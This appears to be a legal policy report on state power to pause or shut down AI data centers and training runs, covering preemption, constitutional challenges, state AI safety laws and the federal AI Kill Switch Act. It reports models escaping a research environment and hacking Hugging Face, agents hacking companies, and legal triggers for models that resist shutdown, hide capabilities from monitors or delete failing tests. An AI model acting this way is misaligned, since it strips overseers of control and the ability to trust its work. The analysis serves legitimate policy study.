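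The exemption could discourage states from preparing for an AI emergency. To set out when officials may shut down AI training, who decides and how the owner can appeal, a statute would have to name AI, which would make it an easy target for preemption. A 1970s disaster law with none of these provisions would be more likely to survive. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a broader version of this objection, which cited nearly 100 measures in 38 states as evidence that legislators consider existing law inadequate for AI.

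### California's pause on nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an industry in which the federal government controls safety and states control whether anyone may build. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had left nuclear safety entirely to the federal government.

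The Supreme Court upheld the pause without dissent in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It agreed with the utilities that the federal government controlled nuclear safety, so a pause on construction "grounded in safety concerns" would have been invalid. But Congress had left states to decide whether they needed more power, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers should pay.

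The outcome then depended on California's reason, which the state said was economic. If nobody found a place for the waste, storage costs could rise unpredictably and reactors might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for plants that produced nothing. The Court accepted this explanation, which a legislative committee's report supported.

The utilities suspected that the real motive was fear of nuclear accidents, but the Court declined to investigate. It noted that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have reached the same result by rejecting each new plant on economic grounds.

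The utilities also argued that the pause obstructed Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. The Court answered that Congress had not wanted nuclear power developed "at all costs" and had let states judge whether it made economic sense. A state could use that answer against a claim that its data center pause obstructs a national policy of AI dominance, if Congress had also left decisions about power and land to the states.

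Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have gone further and allowed a state to refuse new nuclear plants because it considered them unsafe. He reasoned that deciding whether to build a plant differs from regulating how it operates. California has approved no new nuclear plant since the ruling.

### When courts look at motive

A later case in Vermont shows the risk of relying on a stated economic purpose. A 2006 state law required the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to get the legislature's approval to run beyond March 2012. The federal nuclear regulator renewed the plant's license for 20 years, but the legislature had not approved. The plant's owner sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in the owner's favor in 2013.

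Vermont offered economic and environmental reasons for the law, as California had. The judges concluded from the legislative record that safety was the real reason. Legislators and their advisers had discussed avoiding the word "safety" in case the owner sued. Vermont's case is also closer to an AI shutdown than California's, because it concerned a plant that was already running.

The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining. Federal law doesn't regulate uranium mining on private land, but it does regulate the later steps of extracting uranium from the ore and storing the radioactive waste. A company that wanted to mine the largest known deposit in the country, which is in Virginia, argued that the state had banned mining because it feared those later steps.

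Virginia won 6–3, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, warned against searching for hidden motives when a state regulates something Congress has left to it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that the ban was valid because it concerned only mining, but thought Gorsuch's broader discussion of motive unnecessary. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others would have let the company argue that the ban's purpose made it invalid.

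The decision helps a state that acts through land use or electricity, because six justices upheld such a law even while assuming it had a forbidden motive. It helps less when a state law directly regulates the activity under federal control. The decision also did not overrule the 1983 case, so a lower court could still ask why a state had paused construction.

### A halt after Congress takes over AI safety

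Suppose Congress has a federal agency decide whether frontier models are safe enough to train, but leaves land use and retail electricity to the states. One state then makes every customer above 75 MW wait for a new transmission line. In a second, the governor orders a pause on permits for large data centers, citing the danger of AI models. In a third, the governor uses a disaster law to stop a training run because the model has attacked computers elsewhere.

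The first state should win under the 1983 case. The second would have trouble defending its pause under the same case, because the pause rests on a safety judgment that now belongs to the federal agency. It could cite *Virginia Uranium* and argue that it regulated only buildings, but the governor's stated safety reason would be evidence against it. An otherwise identical order would probably stand if the governor had cited a power shortage and had data to support it.

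The third state has the most urgent reason for its order, but its legal position may be the weakest. The order stops the activity that the federal agency supervises, so a narrow reading of motive wouldn't protect it from preemption. The governor's best argument would be that courts don't lightly assume Congress meant to take away a state's traditional power to stop an attack in progress. A clause in the federal law preserving state emergency powers would be much more reliable than that argument.

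This would give officials an incentive to describe a fear of AI as a concern about electricity. A governor who did so would have the same problem as Vermont, because emails and speeches could reveal the real reason. The halt would also last only as long as the stated problem. California's pause has lasted because the country still has no permanent disposal site for high-level nuclear waste, but a transmission shortage ends once someone builds the line.

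A state might find a genuine economic reason more closely tied to the danger of AI. California argued that an unsolved safety problem could leave electricity customers paying for idle reactors. A utility commission could similarly argue that a federal agency might someday shut down an unsafe model, leaving customers to pay for the power lines and plants built to serve its campus. That argument would support delaying service until the developer guaranteed those costs. But a wealthy developer could provide the guarantee, and the commission would then have no reason for further delay.

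### Federal land and military work

State power over a data center is weakest where the federal government owns the land or depends on the computers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A state's control over such a project depends partly on the kind of federal land it is on.

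States have given up jurisdiction over some federal land, including parts of many military bases. State laws passed afterward generally don't apply there unless Congress allows them to. A new state permit requirement or shutdown statute might therefore not apply to a data center on that land.

On most other federal land, state law still applies to private companies unless it conflicts with federal law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The majority reasoned that the state could impose environmental conditions, but assumed that it could not decide how the land should be used. By that reasoning, a state could limit pollution from the generators of a data center on federal land but might not be able to forbid the data center itself.

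States also have some leverage through utility regulation. Since the late 1980s, federal law has generally required federal agencies to follow state utility law when they buy electricity, so a campus on federal land that draws power from a local utility could still depend on a state commission. The state has little such leverage at Oak Ridge, where the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority dominates the power supply, and none over a campus with its own reactor or gas plant.

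#### Contractors on private land

A state can apply its ordinary taxes, permits and utility rules to federal contractors, including companies that sell services to the military. But it can't regulate the federal government directly or treat federal contractors worse than other companies. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to certain federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. A halt covering every large data center in a state would therefore be much safer legally than one that targeted a campus because it served the Pentagon.

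The Justice Department's attempt to end the suit over xAI's turbines suggests what the federal government would argue. The department called the data center "critical to the economy" (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and warned that limits on energy or spare computing capacity could impair its use (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

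Judge Brown considered that argument irrelevant to whether the government could have the case dismissed. It could matter much more to whether a judge orders a shutdown, because courts weigh the public interest before granting an injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court removed limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, largely because it deferred to officers who said the training was vital. A state that needed a court to enforce a halt against a military contractor would face the same deference.

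The Justice Department's defense of xAI could also help a state, because it emphasized that Mississippi, not the federal government, was responsible for the power plant's permits. If Mississippi had required permits, the department would have had to explain why the state's judgment didn't deserve respect.

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt many federal pollution sources from state air rules for up to a year at a time if he finds it to be in the "paramount interest of the United States." The exemption is only for the government's own facilities, so it could protect generators that the Air Force runs at a base but not turbines that xAI owns and runs on private land. To protect those turbines, the government would need a court's help or a valid emergency order from the Energy Secretary.

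## Constitutional claims against a state halt

Even if no federal law conflicts with a halt, a developer can challenge it under the Constitution. The most likely claims concern interstate commerce, property, contracts, due process and speech. Most are weak against a pause on all large new data centers but stronger against an order that shuts down one operating campus. State law can be a bigger obstacle, especially for a governor who acts without the legislature.

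### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses to protect local ones. If a law treats both alike, courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The grower already packed them in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant to comply. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

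The Supreme Court made these challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Nearly all of California's pork came from other states, so producers argued that California was regulating farms elsewhere. The Court held that a law isn't invalid merely because it has large effects in other states, and it rejected the producers' *Pike* claim 5–4. Three justices doubted that judges could weigh producers' costs against voters' moral concerns. The other six would still allow such balancing, so the *Pike* test survives.

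An AI developer could argue that a campus in Texas serves users in every state, and that Texas is disrupting a national service for local reasons. Texas would answer that its order covers a building inside its borders, regardless of who owns it or where its customers live. After *Ross*, the state should usually win, whether it is blocking a new facility, delaying a connection or stopping a running campus. A shutdown burdens commerce the most, but its local benefit is also much larger if it stops a model that is attacking hospitals.

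A halt would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it exempted data centers that served the state's own residents. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a state order that stopped a company from exporting cheap hydroelectric power. New York's pause has a milder version of this problem. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium of New York institutions, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A rival could call that favoritism, although courts are more tolerant when a state favors public institutions and treats all private companies the same.

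### Property

Under the Fifth Amendment, a government that takes private property for public use must pay for it. The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. Landowners argued that any ban on all use of their land, however short, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed 6–3, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended and that planners need time to make good decisions.

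Courts judge most temporary restrictions by three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation of using the property, and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

New York's pause closely resembles the one at Lake Tahoe, since the state is holding permits while it completes a study. An owner's claim would be stronger if the study ran late. Owners of the 17 Texas projects that were ready for power have a better claim than owners of projects in early planning, because they have already spent much more. But a delay of a few months is short compared with the 32 months at Lake Tahoe.

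The owner of a running campus has the strongest claim. It invested billions of dollars with the state's permission, and a shutdown would cut off all its income from the site. If the campus rents for $10 billion a year, a 90-day halt would put about $2.5 billion in rent at issue.

The state would rely on the pandemic cases. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the governor's closure of thousands of businesses and, citing *Tahoe-Sierra*, found no taking. The state could also argue that nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures the public. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied oil companies compensation for depots in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. These arguments work well for a brief shutdown of a campus from which a model is attacking other computers. They are weaker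 if the danger is only predicted, or if the halt continues for months after the attack ends.

Commandeering the campus would be much more expensive, because courts usually treat a government's seizure of a business as a taking requiring compensation, however good the reason. The federal government seized coal mines in 1943 to avert a national strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay one owner for losses incurred while it controlled the mine.

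A claim for compensation rarely stops a halt. Courts generally won't block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward, as the Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A governor who was confident that an AI model was dangerous could therefore shut down the data center running it and leave the state to litigate compensation later.

### Contracts

The Constitution forbids states from passing any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts." Under the current test, restated in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a court first decides whether the law substantially impairs a contract. If it does, the court considers whether the law is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose.

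A halt can disrupt many contracts at once. The developer may have promised a customer computing capacity by a fixed date. It may also owe money to its builders and its utility whether or not the site runs, as under AEP Ohio's minimum bills. A developer could argue that the state had destroyed the value of these agreements without releasing it from its obligations under them.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the state. *Home Building & Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934) upheld a Depression-era Minnesota law that temporarily gave homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure. *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983) let Kansas limit price increases that a natural gas contract allowed, partly because companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect the rules to change. Because electricity is just as heavily regulated, a temporary halt with a serious public purpose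 should survive, though a permanent ban on service to a campus with a 20-year power contract would be harder to defend.

Courts are more skeptical when a state breaks its own promises. If Pennsylvania signed a consent order with a developer and then halted the project for a reason the agreement didn't cover, the developer would have a better claim than one whose contracts were all with private companies.

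Contract disputes over a halt are more likely to be between the companies than with the state. A government order often excuses a party from performing a contract, but this depends on the contract's wording. Kosek and Lee advise owners and builders to check their clauses on delay, damages and events outside their control. National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026) warns that standard versions of these clauses may not suit the political risks that data centers now face.

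### Due process

A state must use fair procedures before it deprives someone of property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's need to act. The owner must first have a property interest, meaning an entitlement under existing law rather than just a hope of receiving something.

Many claims against a permit pause fail because applicants have no entitlement to a discretionary permit, which the agency may lawfully deny. States also don't have to give each company a hearing before adopting a rule for a whole class of companies. However, a developer that has built in reliance on a valid permit may have a vested right to finish. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), New York's highest court ruled for a developer who had spent more than $4 million on an industrial building before the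 town, under pressure from neighbors, revoked the permit.

New York limited this risk by exempting applications that were already complete. Kosek and Lee point out that the order doesn't address permit renewals for projects under construction, but warn that the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) might interpret its powers more broadly. If DEC refused to renew a permit halfway through construction, the developer would have a much better case.

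Customers can also have a property interest in electricity. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility that could cut off customers only for cause had to tell them how to dispute the cutoff. The same utility serves Memphis, where Colossus 2 is. This rule generally does not bind a private utility acting on its own, but it would apply to a state order to disconnect a campus.

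In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal procedure that let inspectors immediately stop work at a mine that posed an imminent danger. The Court relied on the law's standards for issuing the orders and on the prompt review available to operators, including a decision within five days on a request for temporary relief. A governor could defend an AI shutdown on the same grounds if the state gave owners written reasons on the first day and a hearing within a week. Owners would have a serious objection if the state gave them no reasons and no way to contest the order, particularly since the evidence about a model's behavior may be hard to interpret.

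Courts can throw out a government's action over procedural mistakes even when the government had the power to act. According to the National Law Review, a Virginia appeals court threw out the rezoning for Prince William County's Digital Gateway, a large planned data center corridor, because officials hadn't strictly followed the rules on public notice. A county moratorium adopted with similar mistakes could be thrown out for the same reason.

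### Speech

An AI developer could also claim that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment. Developers choose what data a model learns from and how it should respond, somewhat as an editor chooses what to publish. Courts have held that computer code can be speech, and in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A developer could argue by analogy that a state can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting the chips and electricity that speakers need.

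The state would answer a First Amendment claim by arguing that it is regulating a machine's effects. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York tried to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the closure didn't require First Amendment review, because the state was acting against conduct that had nothing to do with selling books. Halting a model that breaks into computers would be easier to defend than that closure, and limiting power use during a shortage would be easier still.

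Even if a court accepted that training was speech, it might apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that don't depend on a speaker's message. Such a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used this test, and unanimously upheld a law that threatened to shut down an app with about 170 million American users.

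| Type of halt | Likely strength of a speech claim |
|---|---|
| Blocking or delaying all sites above a set size | Very weak |
| Blocking or delaying only sites for AI training | Weak to moderate |
| Stopping a campus because its model is attacking computers | Weak |
| Stopping a campus because of the opinions its model expresses | Strong |

The last row matters because a halt would also stop chatbots that run on the same campus. If a governor complained about a chatbot's politics and then declared an emergency at its data center, the developer could argue that the emergency was an excuse for censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike.

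### A governor acting without the legislature

A developer can argue under state law that a governor has exceeded the powers of the office. In New York, the leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A state health council had banned smoking in many indoor places after legislators considered about 40 bills on the subject and failed to agree. New York's highest court struck down the ban because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court relied on four circumstances, which later courts have used as a flexible guide.

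| Circumstance | 1987 smoking ban | 2026 permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing social goals against economic costs | Exemptions for bars, small restaurants and others | Exemptions for research, education, medicine and sites below 50 MW |
| Existing law to build on | Only a general mandate to protect health | Detailed permit and environmental review laws, but none that clearly allows a pause |
| The legislature's record | Repeated failure to agree | A broader pause passed but not signed |
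| Use of agency expertise | Little | Substantial, in studying water, air and the grid |

Either side could use the unsigned bill in its argument. Governor Hochul could say that both houses wanted a pause, and Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the order as the result of discussions between the governor and the legislature. But the legislature passed a broader bill, with requirements on wages, apprenticeships and domestic steel that the order leaves out, as Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes. A developer could argue that a governor may sign or veto a bill but can't enact only the parts she likes. Hochul's office has called the bill complex and in need of more work, according to Kosek and Lee. French's *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (2026) reports that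 some lawmakers still wanted a role after she signed the order.

In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down a governor's order that required many state employees to disclose their finances, because the governor had gone beyond the policy legislators had set. A developer could make the same objection to the pause. New York's Uniform Procedures Act generally gives DEC 15 days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete, and an application counts as complete if DEC misses the deadline. Holding applications for a year looks hard to reconcile with that rule. DEC's best answer is probably that an application can't be complete until its environmental review has reached the required stage.

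New York seems somewhat more likely than not to win, because the pause is temporary and the agencies are doing work they know how to do. Its case would weaken if the study stalled.

A permit pause justified by the dangers of AI would be much more vulnerable under *Boreali*, because DEC has no expertise in AI models and no legislative policy on them to carry out. The existing order might not cover every frontier campus. Davis Polk notes that it excludes facilities used primarily for research, and a developer could claim that exclusion for a campus used only for training and experiments.

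Texas has avoided part of this problem because its utility commission and ERCOT, not the governor, took the binding steps in the August pause.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 pauses

Nobody appears to have sued over New York's order by early December, although Thompson Hine had thought a challenge likely. New York usually allows four months to challenge a state agency's decision, and that period ended in mid-November for the order itself. A developer could still argue that its four months began later, when DEC put the developer's application on hold.

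Developers may have decided that a lawsuit wasn't worth filing. A case could easily take as long as the pause, and a company that plans to build in New York needs the goodwill of the agencies it would be suing. A challenge in Texas would normally start with a complaint to the utility commission, and it isn't clear whether any developer has filed one.

### Right-to-compute laws

A few state legislatures have considered giving data center owners more protection than the Constitution does. Montana passed the first such law, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which requires any government restriction on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Courts usually reserve a test this strict for laws that restrict speech or discriminate by race, and require only a rational basis for ordinary business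 regulation.

Montana's act defines computational resources to include hardware, software, networks and infrastructure. It applies to state agencies, counties and cities, and covers permits, zoning ordinances and administrative practices as well as laws. A permit pause like New York's would therefore have to pass the strict test in Montana, as would a utility commission order that kept data centers off the grid. A private utility that delayed a connection on its own would probably not be covered.

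Montana's act lists four compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- acting against fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from deepfakes and similar content
- preventing or ending nuisances that a data center's physical infrastructure creates

The list doesn't mention public safety in general or electricity shortages, but it isn't exhaustive. Preventing blackouts or a serious cyberattack would almost certainly qualify as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that nothing less restrictive would work. A one-year pause on every large data center might fail this test if the state could have limited noise, water and power use instead, while an order to stop one model from attacking hospitals should pass.

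The state might also argue that the act doesn't protect such a campus at all, because breaking into computers isn't a lawful purpose. The owner would answer that its own purpose, training a model, was lawful. The act's preamble would help the state, since it acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing could seriously endanger public health and safety. But legislators replaced the bill's earlier requirement of "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI with a duty to write a risk management policy.

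#### The first test in Missoula

Local officials in Montana already find the act hard to apply. After Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the county commission's chair, Mark Morse, as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." Commissioners in Butte-Silver Bow voted in September to pursue a temporary moratorium anyway (Thompson, 2026, *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*).

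Missoula went further in October, when its city council broadened the definition of a data center to close what city staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, a local company, sued on November 4. It argues that the city has no compelling interest in stopping the company's expansion and that a blanket ban isn't narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The Goldwater Institute, which represents the company, says the ordinance treats data centers as "the wrong type of business" instead of dealing with noise, light or pollution.

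Missoula can argue that the nuisance exception applies, but a ban on all development is a broad way to prevent noise. If CubCloud AI wins, Montana's local governments will probably have to regulate the effects of data centers one at a time instead of pausing construction.

#### Bills in other states

No other state appears to have followed Montana. New Hampshire's HB 1124 passed the House in March 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it went to interim study after a Senate vote in May and did not become law. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported that the bill's sponsor, Keith Ammon, compared the right to compute to freedom of speech, and that the bill mirrored a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt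 local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reported that legislators in South Carolina and Virginia have also introduced versions.

Ohio's bill matters more for frontier AI because Meta's Prometheus campus is in Ohio. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which lists no floor vote. The committee's text, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a moratorium.

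The Ohio bill has a more useful exception for emergencies than Montana's act. It names "the continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities" as a compelling interest, so utilities could probably still cut power to a data center to protect the grid. It could also justify stopping a model that was attacking a power plant or water system. A governor who feared only that a model might someday attack one would have to persuade a court that the danger was real and that a narrower order wouldn't be enough.

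## State laws written in advance for an AI emergency

A governor who wanted to stop a dangerous training run under existing emergency, utility and permitting laws would have to use them for a purpose they weren't written for. A legislature could instead pass a standby statute, a law that gives officials defined powers once stated conditions are met. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety of frontier AI, but none of them lets an official order a developer to stop.

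### What the enacted laws require

The table compares the texts of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
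| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
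| Power to order a stop | None | None | None |

All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If a company promised to pause training after a bad test result and then kept going, the attorney general could sue for a fine. But the company decides what to promise, and a $1 million fine is very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

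New York and Illinois come slightly closer to a stop power, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, and the state must hold a hearing before imposing it. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts but not its data centers, so in an emergency officials might not know where the company was training the model.

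They might also hear about the emergency late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under the three state laws, a break-in that injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

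California's law also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A county in either state therefore probably couldn't pass its own law in advance for an AI emergency.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the state's law in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The final act has no ban on releases. It also omits audits and whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than in the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety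 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), notes that Illinois later went further than New York by requiring audits.

### California's vetoed shutdown requirement

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill's definition of that term, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown.

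SB 1047 would have put a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters, requiring them to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models. It covered clusters that could perform at least 10^20 calculations a second, enough to reach 10^26 calculations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. The companies would also have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and give the attorney general their records on request. These records would have helped show who was training what, which utilities can't find out.

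Even SB 1047 did not let an official order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction if a developer violated the bill. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $100 million for a $1 billion training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he acknowledged the risks but objected that the bill focused on models' size and cost instead of how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 put those recommendations into law but did not include the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety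 Newsletter #63* called it a weaker sequel.

### Proposals that come close to a halt power

No state appears to have given an official the power to halt AI development, and clear proposals to do so are hard to find. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, like the laws already enacted, center on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The closest state proposal may be the New York State Senate's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, which would require licenses for "high-risk" advanced AI systems and prohibit the development and operation of certain others. A state can use a licensing law to halt AI systems if it can suspend licenses quickly, but it must also review many systems that never cause an emergency.

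On September 3, 2026, the five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to slow down. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, and that the framework should not replace government action. Unlike a state law, a voluntary agreement could cover every state at once, but a company could leave if it saw its rivals gaining.

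In *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, advises local governments to put a binding clause in a data center's energy approval. The clause would let the city reduce or temporarily cut the center's power to keep homes supplied during emergencies such as heat waves. The institute says cities may need the cooperation of utilities or state commissions. A state could adopt a similar clause that also covers AI emergencies, just as it could add such emergencies to agreements like Pennsylvania's consent orders. The clause would bind only projects approved after the state adopted it.

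### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed model for a state law is a federal bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. (A later federal proposal, described in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, goes much further, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.)

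The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million worth of computing to develop. The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that one of four events had occurred:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
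- a model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could order the company to suspend certain users, stop the model from answering requests or shut it down entirely. Under the bill, the secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

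A company under an order must preserve the model weights (the parameters set in training). It must also notify users and confirm that it has complied, and the government then verifies this. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

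The bill is poorly suited to stopping a training run. Its list of shutdown measures doesn't mention training, although the secretary could probably order a stop as a "proportionate" action. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model isn't covered. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could have cited that exception for its escaped models, and the government would have answered that breaking into another company was no longer part of a test.

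#### What a state could copy

A state could copy the graduated measures, the preservation of model weights, the verification and the rule that an appeal doesn't suspend the order. It would replace the federal appeals court with one of its own. It could not easily copy the consultation with the director of national intelligence, who may have information about an attack that governors lack.

The bill's triggers need more work. One of them, pursuing an unintended goal, could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The bill also requires an incident to have already occurred, so the secretary could not act on strong evidence that one is about to happen. It sets no end date for an order and provides no compensation, and a state should add both.

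### Designing a state statute

A workable trigger could require both a listed event and a written finding by the governor. The listed events would be a model breaking into outside computers, copying itself beyond its developer's control or resisting a shutdown. The governor would have to find that letting the model keep running would pose an imminent danger of serious harm. The list would keep a governor from acting on general fear of AI, and the finding would exclude minor malfunctions. For the trigger to be useful, the statute would also need to require faster reporting, perhaps within six hours of any listed event.

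#### Who receives the order

| Recipient | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop one run cleanly and secure copies at every site | May be uncooperative or based in another state |
| Site operator | Shut down particular computers | May not know what its customer is running |
| Utility | Cut grid power to the campus | Stops everyone's work and can't turn off on-site generators |

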